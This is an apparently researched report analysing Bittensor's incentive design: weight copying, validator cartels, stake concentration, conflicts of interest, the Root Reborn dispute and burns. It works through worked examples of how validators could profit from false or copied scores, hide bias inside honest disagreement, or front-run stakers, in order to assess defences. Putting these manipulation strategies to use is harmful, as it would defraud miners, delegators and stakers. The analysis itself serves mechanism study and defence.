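It is doubtful how much of this applies to the present network, because the tests compared liquid alpha with a fixed rate of 0.9, at which nine tenths of a bond comes from the current round. The default is now 0.1, and a guide that Bittensor updated in August 2026 gives about 0.025 as typical. But the default range for liquid alpha is still 0.7 to 0.9, according to Learn Bittensor's *Liquid Alpha*. An owner who switched on liquid alpha without changing that range would apparently make bonds move much faster, so a copier could catch up faster.

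The rule has changed since the tests. Liquid alpha now works only with Yuma Consensus 3, and the rate for each validator-miner pair depends on how far the validator is from the consensus. There appears to be no published test of this version against copiers.

### When copiers hold much of the stake

Copying old scores loses money only if the consensus changes, and copiers can stop it from changing. If copiers hold more than half the stake and all submit the last published consensus, the stake-weighted median stays the same, whatever the validators who do the grading find. A validator that reports a miner's improvement then loses money, while the copiers lose nothing. The 2024 simulation could not show this effect because its artificial copier held only 5 percent of the stake.

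Mentat Minds argues in an essay that when copiers ignore one another and follow only the working validators, a single working validator can skew the consensus more easily. A working validator with 10 percent of the stake could set most of the subnet's pay if copiers with another 60 percent repeated its scores.

Inference Labs reports that some subnet owners nevertheless allow copying because it saves bandwidth and computing. Validators that don't want to grade have also had an openly permitted alternative since September 2024. Taostats' *Are parent hotkeys the new Weight copying?* describes how they can earn from their stake without running a validator on the subnet themselves.

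### Measurements since 2024

There appears to be no public count of copiers, or of the stake they control, for 2025 or 2026. In August 2025 the staking company TrustedStake, while promoting its own service, said that the difference in returns between copiers and other validators was "now negligible". The Tao Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reports the claim without data. Even if the claim is correct, equal returns would still favor copiers, because they don't pay for grading.

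FlowSniper Research's *The Subnet Hierarchy* (2026) has the best available figures on returns. It compares what 25 large validators earned for their delegators on 128 subnets. On the typical subnet, the best validator's 90-day return was 1.12 times the median. One operator had the best return on 66 subnets and another on 30. FlowSniper concludes that good validators perform well on every subnet.

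Good grading could explain these returns, but it would be surprising for one operator to grade best on so many unrelated tasks. Systematic copying would also produce high returns everywhere. So would a low commission, since these are returns after commission, although FlowSniper's earlier work on root staking found that the advertised commission barely predicted returns. The figures cannot separate these explanations. FlowSniper discloses that it delegates by default to the operator with 30 wins.

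### Why matching scores do not prove copying

The scores are public once opened, so a network might try to catch copiers by looking for matches. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* defines one validator's scores as a copy of another's if they always stay within ε of scores the other gave more than δ rounds earlier. By this test, two validators, A and B, can each count as a copier of the other. If both sets of scores rise and fall repeatedly, B's may follow A's by one round, while A's match what B gave several rounds before.

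A validator could also abuse the definition by briefly publishing many different sets of scores, so that everyone else's later scores would count as copies of its own. An honest validator with a slow connection could look like a copier because its scores always arrive late.

Good grading should also produce matching scores. If miners forecast the weather, every competent validator will give nearly the same scores, and Yuma Consensus pays them for agreeing. A rule against similar scores would punish these validators for the same agreement. Copiers could also evade the rule. If D moved a random 0.01 of its weight from one miner to another each round, its scores would no longer match the consensus exactly, and it would lose at most about 1 percent of its dividend.

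Inference Labs proposes that each validator submit a zero-knowledge proof, which would cryptographically prove that it ran the subnet's scoring program correctly without revealing the data it used. The proof would include the validator's identity so that nobody could reuse it. Validators without a valid proof would lose part of their weight. In Inference Labs' simulation, a 40 percent penalty left a copier worse off than if it had delegated. Commit-reveal had not achieved this on any subnet in Opentensor's tests. Inference Labs has an interest in the proposal because it recommends its own subnet for producing the proofs.

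The proof would cover the calculation but not its input data. A validator could invent miner responses that made the program return the expected consensus, then prove that it had run the program correctly on them. Inference Labs acknowledges this and suggests combining the proofs with commit-reveal and with peer prediction, which pays evaluators based on how their reports compare. Opentensor had also proposed peer prediction for tasks without ground truth.

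### Sharing scores in private

Time-lock encryption hides scores only on the chain. The validator that wrote them still has a readable copy and can send it to anyone before the deadline. D then gets fresh scores despite the delay. An operator that runs two validators can use one's scores for the other without sending a message.

A may benefit from sharing its scores. Suppose A, B, C and D now hold a quarter of the stake each, and A, B and C give the same scores as in the first example. If D grades for itself and submits 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A loses 0.1 of its weight to clipping. If D instead submits A's scores, A and D together hold half the stake behind those scores, and the consensus weight of the first miner rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A and D keep all their weight, while B and C still keep 0.9. A's share of the dividends rises from 24.3 to 26.3 percent, and D has done no grading. D cannot tell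 whether A's scores are honest, but because half the stake backs them, neither validator loses weight to clipping even if they are dishonest.

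## How much stake does a cartel of validators need?

A cartel with more than half the stake controls a subnet's pay outright. If it has less than half, its gains depend on how much the honest validators disagree and how much useful work its own miners do.

### When a cartel holds the majority

Suppose validators A and B again grade honestly, but C now holds 55 percent of the stake. C still owns miner Y and gives it everything.

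| Validator | Share of stake | Score for X | Score for Y | Weight left after clipping | Share of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.1% |
| B | 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.5% |
| C | 55% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 89.4% |

Only 45 percent of the stake gives X any weight, so X's consensus weight is zero and the chain removes everything A and B gave it. Y's consensus weight is 1, and Y takes all of the miners' pay. With the full bonds penalty and no smoothing, C's share of the dividends is

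0.55 × 1 / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 1) = 0.55 / 0.615 = 89.4%

If C had scored as B did, Y would have received 17.9 percent of the miners' pay and C 56.4 percent of the dividends. The false score therefore raises C's income from both pools. The loss L deters a minority cartel but is negative for a majority, and clipping now penalizes A and B. The result is the same whether C is one validator or several acting together.

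Bittensor's foundation has used a large stake to override a subnet's scoring. According to *dTAO mechanism out of control?* (tzedonn, 2025), an opinion piece by a crypto-token writer, an anonymous owner had turned subnet 28 into a meme-coin scheme that paid miners for holding its token. The foundation used its root stake to run validator code that encouraged holders to sell, and the token lost 98 percent of its value within hours. The foundation was shutting down what it saw as an abuse, but a holder seeking profit could use the same power.

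### The two-team model

To study smaller cartels, Bittensor models a subnet as a contest between two teams. The honest team's validators hold a share Sₕ of the stake, which is more than half, and its miners supply a share Wₕ of the useful work. The cartel has the rest of both. Honest validators weight miners by the useful work they supply, so they give a total weight of Wₕ to honest miners and 1 − Wₕ to the cartel's miners. The cartel's validators can divide their weight however they like.

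Both teams add all their pay to their stake. If the honest team receives a share Eₕ of the pay, and new tokens equal a fraction τ of the existing stake, its share of the stake becomes

Sₕ′ = (Sₕ + τ × Eₕ) / (1 + τ)

The honest team keeps its share only if Eₕ is at least Sₕ. Otherwise its share shrinks round by round, and it may eventually lose its majority.

A cartel can gain stake in this model without lying. Suppose all validators agree and score truthfully. Honest miners then receive Wₕ of the miners' pay and honest validators receive Sₕ of the dividends. Since the two pools are equal,

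Eₕ = (Sₕ + Wₕ) / 2

The honest team keeps its share of the stake, Sₕ, only if its share of the useful work, Wₕ, is at least as large. An honest team with 60 percent of the stake must therefore supply at least 60 percent of the useful work. If it supplies less, the other team gains stake because its miners are doing more than their share.

Lying does not help the cartel when the honest validators all agree. If the cartel gives all its weight to its own miners, it loses more in dividends than those miners gain. The honest team can then hold 60 percent of the stake with only 55.6 percent of the useful work.

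### What disagreement adds

Real validators disagree, so Bittensor simulated subnets with 512 participants, 64 of them validators. The simulation drew validators' stakes and scores at random from bell curves and varied the spread of the scores. For an honest team with 60 percent of the stake, it found these requirements:

| Standard deviation of scores, relative to their mean | Useful work honest miners must supply |
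|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 73% |

The first row matches the result for truthful scoring, so manipulation accounts for the additional 7 and 13 points. Bittensor says real subnets typically show a spread of 20 to 40 percent, but gives no data.

Bittensor derives a "40% stake + 30% utility attack" from these results. When disagreement is high, a cartel with 40 percent of the stake whose miners supply 30 percent of the useful work can gain a majority over time. If everyone agreed and scored truthfully, the cartel would receive 35 percent of the pay, and its share of the stake would fall.

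Disagreement among honest validators helps the cartel because a weight counts only if half of all stake, including the cartel's, supports it. A cartel with 40 percent of stake needs another 10 percent to set the consensus weight of its own miner, and it gets this from the sixth of honest stake that rates that miner most highly. If the cartel scores an honest miner low, five sixths of the honest stake must support a weight before it counts, so the least generous honest validators decide the consensus.

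Suppose six honest validators hold 10 percent of the stake each, and the cartel holds the other 40 percent. There is one honest miner, X, and one cartel miner, Y, which does 30 percent of the useful work. When the honest validators agree, they all score Y at 0.3. When they disagree, they score it at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which still averages 0.3. Each validator gives the rest of its weight to X.

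| Honest validators | Cartel's scores for X / Y | Y's share of miners' pay | Cartel's share of dividends | Cartel's share of both pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.7 / 0.3 | 30.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Agree | 0.5 / 0.5 | 32.6% | 34.8% | 33.7% |
| Agree | 0 / 1 | 41.7% | 16.7% | 29.2% |
| Disagree | 0.7 / 0.3 | 28.7% | 42.6% | 35.6% |
| Disagree | 0.5 / 0.5 | 40.9% | 43.0% | 41.9% |
| Disagree | 0 / 1 | 52.1% | 27.4% | 39.7% |

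The cartel does best by scoring both miners at 0.5, as the most generous honest validator does. The cartel and that validator together hold half the stake, so Y's consensus weight rises to 0.5 and X's falls to 0.6. Four of the six honest validators lose pay to clipping, but the cartel loses none. The cartel earns 41.9 percent of the pay with 40 percent of the stake, so its share of the stake grows.

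The cartel's share of the stake grows slowly at first, from 40 percent to only about 40.2 percent by the time new tokens have added a tenth to the total stake. But its advantage increases with its stake. At 45 percent, the same scores would bring it 47.2 percent of the pay.

Whether the honest team keeps its share of the stake is a weak test of its safety. In the last row of the table, the cartel receives 39.7 percent of the pay, slightly less than its share of the stake, so the honest team passes this test. But Y receives more than half of the miners' pay for 30 percent of the work. The cartel also earns more than it would by scoring truthfully, which is what matters to members who sell their tokens instead of staking them.

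A cartel can therefore profit from false scores with much less than 40 percent of the stake. Suppose it has 25 percent and the six honest validators share the rest equally, with the same disagreement. Scoring the miners 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.7 and 0.3 raises the cartel's share of both pools from 27.7 to 29.6 percent.

### How the settings change the result

Bittensor also varied the payment rules, again with an honest team holding 60 percent of the stake. The last value listed for each setting is the default.

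| Setting | Value | Useful work honest miners must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds penalty (β) | 0 | 78% |
| | 0.5 | 76% |
| | 1 | 73% |
| Validators' part of the pay that they share with miners (ξ) | 0 | 82% |
| | 0.25 | 78% |
| | 0.5 | 73% |

Removing the bonds penalty adds only five points to the requirement. Paying validators less relative to miners has a larger effect, because validators then have fewer dividends to lose. The simulation predates the October 2026 upgrade that lets owners change how pay is split between the two. An owner who kept the usual 18 percent, gave miners 61.5 percent and left validators 20.5 percent would produce the case where ξ is 0.25.

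Raising the threshold κ makes it harder for a cartel to inflate its own miners' scores but easier for it to suppress other miners' scores. A group with at least κ of the stake can raise its own miner's consensus weight to 1, and a group with more than 1 − κ can reduce any other miner's to zero. At κ = 0.5, either takes about half the stake. Lowering κ to 0.4 would let a cartel with 40 percent inflate its own miners' scores without any honest support. Raising it to 0.6 would let a cartel with slightly more than 40 percent reduce every honest miner's weight to zero. In Bittensor's simulations with κ at 0.6, an honest team with less than 60 percent of the stake had no protection, even if its miners did all the useful work.

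Bittensor calls these results guarantees, but they hold only under the model's assumptions. The model assumes that honest validators' errors are random and average out to the right answer, so it doesn't cover the case where they all use the same flawed test. It also assumes that neither side buys stake or attracts new delegators. The simulation covers only one round and omits bond smoothing. But it also assumes that all dishonest validators work together, which makes the cartel stronger than several small rival cartels would be.

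### How concentrated the stake was before 2025

A cartel can assemble 40 or 50 percent of the stake more easily when fewer people control it. Lui and Sun collected 6.66 million daily records from the 64 subnets active between March 20, 2023 and February 12, 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. Their share ranged from 38 percent to nearly 100 percent across subnets and was below half in only three. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets together held a majority of the stake. In mid-sized subnets, a majority typically required 1 to 2 percent of wallets.

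These percentages make votes look more concentrated among validators than they were, because they also count the wallets of miners, who can work without much stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1 percent still held 66 percent of the stake in the median subnet.

The percentages are also hard to convert into numbers of people. A subnet normally has room for 256 accounts at once, yet some subnets in the data had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, so the totals must include many that had since left. One percent of 10,000 wallets would be a large cartel of 100. But Lui and Sun tested a stake cap on snapshots of single days, weeks and months, and there too, 1 to 2 percent of wallets were enough for a majority. In a full subnet on a single day, that would be about three to five wallets.

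The number of wallets can also differ from the number of owners, since one person can hold several wallets and an exchange can hold tokens for thousands of customers in one. FlowSniper Research's *The Coordination Map* looked for wallets acting in unison in 8.1 million staking transactions, over about ten months ending in 2026. It found 420 clusters, but classed about 285 of them as crowds leaving a falling subnet at the same time. Some of the rest were hard to explain as coincidence. On subnet 66, two wallets moved stake between accounts 14,311 times, and 96 percent of the moves came within five blocks of each other. FlowSniper does not claim to have proved common ownership, and wallets that move stake together do not necessarily score together. Still, a count of wallets could overstate the number of independent owners.

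Older subnets were less concentrated. Lui and Sun measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all holders' shares. After about six months, the index leveled off near 0.08, the value for 12 or 13 equal holders. Their data predate subnet tokens, so they cannot show who holds the votes now. Lui and Sun also work for another company in the field and may have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor, though the records they used are public.

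### Concentration in 2026

Subnet tokens made it possible to buy influence in one subnet at a time. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) puts the combined market value of all alpha tokens in March 2026 at about $1.4 billion across 128 subnets, an average of about $11 million per subnet, compared with $3.4 billion for TAO. Buying control of an average subnet would therefore cost millions of dollars, although large purchases would push up the price and root TAO also carries votes.

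An outsider who adds new stake must add as much as all existing validators hold to reach half of the total, and two thirds of that amount to reach 40 percent. Buying stake from existing holders takes less, because it also reduces the stake that others hold.

There appears to be no 2026 study covering every subnet, but the stakes are public. Taostats' *Subnet Metagraph* lists the alpha and root stake behind each validator. Adding these up for four subnets, with root TAO counted at 0.18, gives the following shares of the validators' voting stake:

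| Subnet | Largest validator | Two largest together |
|---|---|---|
| First Taostats snapshot | 60% | 87% |
| Second Taostats snapshot | 70% | 79% |
| Third Taostats snapshot | 49% | 59% |
| Fourth Taostats snapshot | 34% | 68% |

On two of these subnets, a single validator could set all the miners' pay, as C did in the majority example. On the third, the largest validator would need one small ally, and on the fourth, the two largest could do it together. This is not evidence that any of them have done so, and four subnets are too few to represent the network.

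At the other extreme, The Tao Daily's *Taoswap Introduces New Subnet Indices to Measure Decentralization in Bittensor* reports that a majority on subnet 93 requires 64 holders. But that figure counts token holders, most of whom delegate their stake. If all 64 had delegated to the same validator, that validator would control a majority of the vote alone. The relevant number for a cartel is therefore how many validators it must recruit, but the number of holders also matters to people trying to stop it, because holders can move their stake elsewhere.

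### Would a cap on stake help?

Lui and Sun propose capping how much of any one wallet's stake counts, preferably at the 88th percentile. A wallet with more would vote as if it held exactly that amount. When they applied the cap to the recorded stakes, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2 percent to about 20 percent. Gentler formulas, which shrink large stakes without a fixed limit, only doubled or tripled it.

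The test left every holding unchanged, but a cap gives large holders a reason to split their tokens among several accounts. Suppose one owner has 600,000 tokens in a single validator, and 20 other validators have 20,000 each. A cap at the 88th percentile would count only 20,000 of the owner's tokens, reducing the owner's share of the vote from 60 percent to 4.8 percent. If the cap were fixed at 20,000, the owner could regain the full 60 percent by spreading the tokens over 30 accounts.

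Setting the cap at a percentile makes evasion even easier, because the owner can change the cap by opening accounts. If the owner splits the stake into four accounts of 150,000 each, they are the four largest of 24 accounts, or almost 17 percent. The 88th percentile is then 150,000, so the cap removes nothing. The owner has to pay for three more registrations but can submit the same scores from all four accounts.

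Networks began counting tokens because of this problem of fake identities. Motepalli and Jacobsen (2023), in *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?*, proposed weighting votes by the square root of stake. On data from ten proof-of-stake blockchains, their method roughly doubled the average number of validators needed to halt a chain. But it too rewards splitting stake among accounts, which is pointless only when every token counts equally. Under square-root weighting, a single account with 10,000 tokens would have a weight of 100, while 100 accounts with 100 tokens each would have a combined weight of 1,000.

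Token holders on Cardano, a proof-of-stake blockchain, delegate their stake to pools. For years, Cardano has capped the amount of stake on which each pool can earn rewards. The University of Edinburgh's *Pool splitting behaviour and equilibrium properties in Cardano rewards scheme* (2022) acknowledges that this can encourage operators to run several pools. Cardano tries to prevent this by paying more to pools whose operators pledge more of their own tokens.

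The bonus has not been enough. *SPO incentives*, an analysis by Input Output, the company that developed Cardano, found that the number of operators with several pools had grown from 23 to 85. Over the same period, their pools increased from 135 to 660, and their share of the stake in productive pools rose from 65 to 76 percent. The cap may not have caused all of this growth, since large operators can also attract delegators for other reasons, but it did not stop the stake from concentrating. Input Output's *Where stake concentrates across the pool population* points out that counting pools separately hides this concentration.

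A newer Cardano proposal would limit a pool's rewards to 100 times its operator's pledge. Henin (2026) explains that splitting a pool would not change the total limit, because the operator would have to split the pledge too. Henin also found that 42 of the 48 largest operators with several pools forgo the pledge bonus entirely, so the present incentive barely affects them.

Bittensor could apply the same principle to votes by capping a validator's voting stake at, for example, ten times its own tokens. An operator with 50,000 tokens could then vote with at most 500,000, however many accounts it opened. This would make validators risk more of their own money when they score falsely. It would not stop a cartel that owns most of the stake, and it would exclude good graders who have little money.

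## What can a validator gain when it also owns a miner or its tokens?

A validator that secretly owns a miner keeps any extra pay that its scores bring the miner. The payment formulas penalize the validator only when its scores differ from those of other validators, so when honest validators disagree, it can often favor its miner without penalty.

### The interest that bonds create

By design, a validator's bonds already give it a financial interest in the miners it grades. Bittensor describes bonds as a way for validators to "speculate" on promising newcomers.

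Bonds usually give a validator little reason to prefer one miner over another, because a validator that scores near the consensus holds a similar share of the bonds in each miner. Suppose again that validators A, B and C hold 40, 30 and 30 percent of the stake. A scores miners X and Y at 0.9 and 0.1, B scores them at 0.8 and 0.2, and C gives them the 0.85 and 0.15 it believes they deserve. With the full bonds penalty and no smoothing, C holds 30.5 percent of the bonds in X and 34.6 percent of those in Y.

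If one alpha of miners' pay moves from X to Y, one alpha of dividends moves with it, because the two pools are equal. C then gains 0.346 − 0.305, or about 0.04 alpha, if its bonds stay the same. If C owned Y, it would also gain the whole alpha of miners' pay, about 25 times its gain in dividends.

The interest from bonds can be stronger in a subnet that lowers the penalty in order to reward discovery. A validator that supported a newcomer before anyone else might hold 80 percent of the bonds in it and 30 percent of those in other miners. It would gain half an alpha of dividends for every alpha of pay that moved from the others to the newcomer. Anyone can see how large this interest is because the chain calculates bonds from public scores, but the chain has no record of who owns a miner.

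### Interests the chain does not record

Owning a miner is the most direct outside interest a validator can have. A subnet's owner receives the same share whichever miner wins, so an owner that runs no miners has little reason to prefer one of them.

A subnet owner may also vote with other people's stake. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026), a guide to root staking and the release notes for a July 2026 upgrade, explains that when a validator registers on root, its voting weight in each subnet goes to that subnet's owner unless the validator has opted out beforehand. The same default applies to new subnets. *Root Reborn* puts the TAO staked on root at 5.44 million. At the rate of 0.18, that is about 979,000 units of voting weight in every subnet. If nobody opted out, the owner of a new subnet would start with all of it. At one alpha per block, participants would need about 136 days to earn as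 much.

Holding a subnet's alpha can deter a validator from grading badly, but it also gives the validator a reason to direct money to that subnet when it can, whatever the quality of the work. A miner or subnet owner can also pay a validator privately, and that payment counts as G, the outside gain in the inequality from the first section.

### How bias can hide inside honest disagreement

Suppose C does own Y, through an unconnected account. It believes that Y deserves 0.15, but B has honestly given Y 0.2, so C can report B's scores as its own:

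| C's scores for X / Y | Y's share of miners' pay | C's share of dividends | C's share of both pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 / 0.15 (what it believes) | 13.5% | 31.1% | 22.3% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 (the same as B) | 16.7% | 31.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.75 / 0.25 (more generous than B) | 16.9% | 30.2% | 23.5% |

By matching B's score, C raises its combined income from 22.3 to 24.0 percent. With 147.6 alpha in each pool, the gain is about 5 alpha a round, or 99 a day, and nearly all of it comes from Y's pay. C's dividends also rise slightly, so L, the loss that is supposed to deter false scores, is just below zero. C gains less if it goes beyond B's score, because clipping then starts to reduce its dividends.

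X's share of the miners' pay drops from 86.5 to 83.3 percent. A has changed nothing, but its share of the dividends drops from 39.4 to 37.5 percent because C's vote has moved the consensus away from A's scores. B's share of the dividends rises from 29.5 to 31.3 percent.

C can gain more when the honest validators disagree more. If A had scored the miners 0.95 and 0.05 and B had scored them 0.75 and 0.25, C could have gained 3.5 percentage points instead of 1.7 by matching B.

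These scores can't prove that C is cheating, because B gave the same scores and has no financial interest in Y. A longer record might help, since a validator with a particular taste should keep agreeing with whichever validator shares it, while an owner earns most by agreeing with whoever grades its miner most generously at the time. If A began grading Y more generously than B did, and C promptly switched from agreeing with B to agreeing with A, taste would be a poor explanation. C could avoid this pattern by always following B, but it would give up some of the gain. An investigator would also need a reason to examine C and Y out of all the validator-miner pairs in the subnet.

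### Companies with several roles

Some companies have openly held more than one role in Bittensor. Fortune (2024) reported that Foundry, a Bitcoin mining company owned by Digital Currency Group (DCG), was a Bittensor validator and ran a subnet for predicting the S&P 500. Root validators at that time voted on how to divide new TAO among the subnets, so a root validator that owned a subnet could vote on its own subnet's income. Fortune's report does not show that Foundry favored its own subnet.

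DCG then gathered much of its Bittensor business in a subsidiary called Yuma. When it launched, Yuma offered capital to subnet builders and ran the network's third-largest validator, according to The Block's *DCG launches new Bittensor-focused subsidiary Yuma, doubling down on decentralized AI investments* (2024). In The Block's *DCG's decentralized AI subsidiary Yuma hires TradeBlock co-founders to C-Suite*, a Yuma executive said that the company was validating on more than 120 subnets and mining on others, and that it had provided capital to 15 subnet operators. In October 2025, Yuma announced two funds that invest in subnet tokens, with $10 million from DCG.

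These statements show that Yuma has had a financial interest in subnets it validates. If the network had its present 128 subnets and the 15 operators each ran a different one, Yuma must have been validating on at least eight of the subnets it had funded. The statements do not show that Yuma graded its own miners, because the executive said the mining took place on other subnets. They are also not evidence of false scoring.

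No public on-chain study appears to match validators with the miners they own. High returns don't prove that a validator owns miners, because it can earn them without owning anything it grades. Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, says that the largest validator, tao.bot, owns no subnets and consistently earns top returns.

Bittensor's written norm on conflicts of interest is weak. Under the *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)*, validators should avoid material conflicts with subnets and state them clearly "when necessary". Owners should not mine their own subnets in ways that undermine fair competition, but the code does not bar them from mining in other ways. The code is unofficial and relies on validators to enforce it.

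### The dispute over Root Reborn

In 2026 a proposed change to root staking started a public argument about these conflicts of interest. Holders of root TAO receive part of every subnet's alpha, and the chain used to sell that alpha for TAO as soon as it arrived. By Bittensor's figures, it was selling about 983 TAO's worth a day in July 2026, or $185,000. In June, *Root Reborn* (unconst, 2026) proposed letting each root validator choose which subnets' alpha to buy with its stakers' rewards. The chain would keep each validator's purchases in a basket until the stakers claimed them as TAO.

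One argument for the change was that constant selling pushes alpha prices down. Reinvested rewards could also grow, and validators that had only passed rewards along would have to earn their position by investing well. According to the proposal, validators could also act together to keep money away from subnets they judged to be bad actors.

Steeves defended the plan in a public discussion summarized in TAO Daily's *Const Explains Root Reborn*. He pointed out that TrustedStake, Mentat Minds and Crucible Labs were already reinvesting stakers' rewards by hand, and argued that moving the practice onto the chain would make it visible and easier to compare. Under the older system of root votes, he said, a validator that voted badly risked little more than angry complaints on Discord, whereas under the new plan its stakers would earn less and could leave.

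Yuma opposed the Root Reborn design. The TAO Outsider commentary *Yuma is right to slow down the Root Reborn conversation* dates Yuma's article to June 18, three days after the proposal. According to TAO Daily's *Yuma Weighs In on Root Reborn's Design*, Yuma's main concern was self-dealing, because a validator that holds a subnet's tokens gains by sending rewards there, even if another subnet would serve its stakers better. Yuma also warned that subnet operators could privately pay validators in return for purchases, and that the chain could not police these payments.

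Yuma compared the plan to LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that banks used to set by reporting their own estimates. After a scandal over self-interested reporting, markets moved towards rates based on actual transactions. Yuma also objected that, under the original design, stakers would lose those rewards if their validator chose no subnets. It added that validators could copy the competitor with the best returns and undercut its fees, until careful investing was no longer profitable.

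Yuma had financial reasons both to support and to oppose the plan. It had about 800,000 TAO staked with it, so the plan would have given it a good deal of the power it was warning about. The plan should also have helped Yuma's subnet investments by reducing sales of alpha. But it would have given ordinary stakers a managed basket of subnet tokens, which could have competed with the subnet token funds that Yuma sells. These interests are a reason to examine Yuma's motives, but they do not weaken the argument about self-dealing, which applies to Yuma as much as to anyone.

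TAO Daily's *Top 10 Frequently Asked Questions About the Root Reborn Proposal* reports supporters' reply that each validator's influence would be small compared with the whole market. A validator's influence on a single subnet could still be large. If all of Yuma's 800,000 TAO were on root, they would earn about 145 TAO a day in rewards. The chain was adding about 1,321 TAO a day to the subnets' trading pools, an average of 17 for each of the 77 active subnets. Yuma could therefore have sent one subnet more than eight times that average each day.

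### Could stakers get out first?

Steeves said that a validator's scheme to buy into its own subnet and then sell defeats itself, because the stakers now hold that subnet's alpha too and can sell before the validator does. His argument holds only if the stakers do sell first.

Suppose a subnet's trading pool holds 15,000 TAO and 750,000 alpha, and each trade keeps the product of the two amounts constant, as is common. Assume there are no fees or other traders. A validator privately owns 50,000 alpha, which it could sell for 937.5 TAO. It then spends 3,000 TAO of its stakers' rewards on the subnet's alpha, which is about three weeks of rewards for a validator of Yuma's size. The purchase adds 125,000 alpha to the stakers' basket and raises the price by 44 percent.

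| Who sells first | Validator receives | Stakers receive for their 3,000 TAO |
|---|---|---|
| Stakers | 937.5 TAO | 3,000 TAO |
| Validator | 1,333.3 TAO | 2,604.2 TAO |

If the stakers sell first, they recover their 3,000 TAO and the validator gains nothing. If the validator sells first, it gains 395.8 TAO and the stakers lose the same amount. Steeves is right that stakers can defeat the scheme, but they don't know when the validator plans to sell.

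He also argued that bad choices would soon show up in the returns. In this example, they would show up too late. Bittensor values a basket at what its holdings would fetch if sold, so the validator cannot make its results look better just by pushing up a price. But the basket is still worth 3,000 TAO until the validator makes its own sale, and the returns fall only then.

He also argued that manipulating returns inside a subnet is hard, because other validators can match the best returns by copying scores or assigning their stake to a good validator. This does not answer Yuma's objection, which was about which subnet's tokens a validator buys.

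FlowSniper Research's *Root Reborn* takes no side but warns that a few validators could end up directing most of the money. It notes that four validators "win" 91 percent of the subnets and that one wins 52 percent. At one point it treats the 52 percent as that validator's share of the votes, but the figure comes from an earlier comparison of validators' returns and does not measure control over root rewards. FlowSniper's own position is also relevant because it runs tao.bot.

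### What Bittensor adopted

The July 2026 upgrade went ahead with the validators' choice of subnets switched off. Rewards stayed in the alpha of the subnet that paid them, so stakers no longer lost their rewards if their validator did nothing. This met one of Yuma's objections. A later version let validators choose subnets but allowed no more than a sixteenth of the rewards to go to any one subnet.

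The next design dropped this system and let validators trade one holding in the basket for another. According to the guide to root staking, the new design is running on the test network but not yet on the main one. Each trade must stay within 2 percent of the subnet's current and recent average prices and within a daily limit on turnover. No purchase may leave a holding above a sixteenth of the basket's value, or above a set share of the alpha in the subnet's pool.

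These limits slow self-dealing. In the example, the validator could put 3,000 TAO into its own subnet only if the whole basket were worth at least 48,000 TAO, which would take about eleven months to accumulate from rewards of 145 TAO a day. Yuma deserves only part of the credit, because unconst had already listed guards against self-dealing among the work still to do.

The limits restrict the size and price of trades, whether or not the validator owns the subnet it buys into. A validator with tokens in three subnets could still fill three sixteenths of its basket with those tokens. A subnet operator could also still pay a validator privately, though it has less reason to when the validator can buy less.

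### Burning miners' pay

Validators can also affect how money flows between subnets by burning a subnet's miner pay. They burn it by jointly giving all their weight to the subnet owner's account. Bittensor says validators have done this throughout the network's history.

A burn requires the support of half the stake, and the formulas then give the remaining validators an incentive to join. Suppose A and B, with 70 percent of the stake, assign all their weight to the owner's account while C continues to grade miners. Clipping works against the minority, as it does with a majority cartel. It removes all of C's weight, so A and B split the validators' whole pool and C earns nothing.

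Smoothing, which usually spreads such a loss over many rounds, may not help C here. After smoothing, the chain rescales the bonds in each account so they add up to 1. If nobody had scored the owner's account before, then after one round A and B would hold all the bonds in it and C's dividend would drop to zero.

If A tried to burn alone with 40 percent of the stake, the owner's account would have no consensus weight, and A would gradually lose its dividends. A validator that cares only about income should therefore join a burn whenever it expects at least half the stake to do so, whatever it thinks of the subnet. The draft code presents this pressure as a strength, because unwilling validators can be "economically induced to go along". But it also describes burns as the result of validators' independent decisions, and a decision is not very independent if refusing means losing income.

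The draft gives two reasons to trust validators with this power. They tend to hold a lot of TAO, which loses value when scams spread, and delegators can leave a validator that abuses its position. Both restrain validators, but the first is weaker when a validator also has money in particular subnets. New TAO goes to subnets according to their alpha prices, so a validator invested in one subnet could gain if a burn drove miners out of a competing subnet and that subnet's price fell.

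A burn destroys only the miners' pay, so validators keep all their dividends and avoid the work of grading. At the default rates, it destroys 147.6 alpha a round that miners might have sold, which could support the price for validators that hold the token. Burning is a blunt way to punish a dishonest owner, because honest miners on the subnet lose everything they would have earned while the owner keeps its standing 18 percent. The owner does suffer if it also runs miners or if the alpha price falls.

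The draft includes procedures meant to prevent abuse. Except in emergencies, validators should warn the owner, explain what has to change, and publish their evidence and a timeline. They should apply the same standards to every subnet, regardless of personal relationships, and a subnet that has fixed the problem can ask for a new review. The chain does not check whether validators followed these procedures before it burns the pay.

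Outsiders can find it hard to judge a cutoff in payments. Covenant AI, whose model on subnet 3 had drawn wide interest, left Bittensor in 2026. Its grievances included the suspension of payments to its subnets, according to Value the Markets' *Covenant AI's Departure Triggers Sharp Decline in Bittensor's TAO Token*. Steeves countered that Bittensor was about to launch subnets that would function independently. Covenant AI's complaint is an allegation by one party to a dispute, and it does not establish who stopped the payments or whether validators coordinated their scores to stop them.

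## Can an outsider bribe evaluators who are paid to agree?

In theory an outsider can, and a successful bribe may cost nothing. Evaluators who are paid to agree will give a false answer if each expects the others to give it. The briber therefore only has to promise to compensate those who give the false answer if they end up in the minority. If most evaluators give that answer, the briber owes nothing.

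### Why voters might settle on the truth

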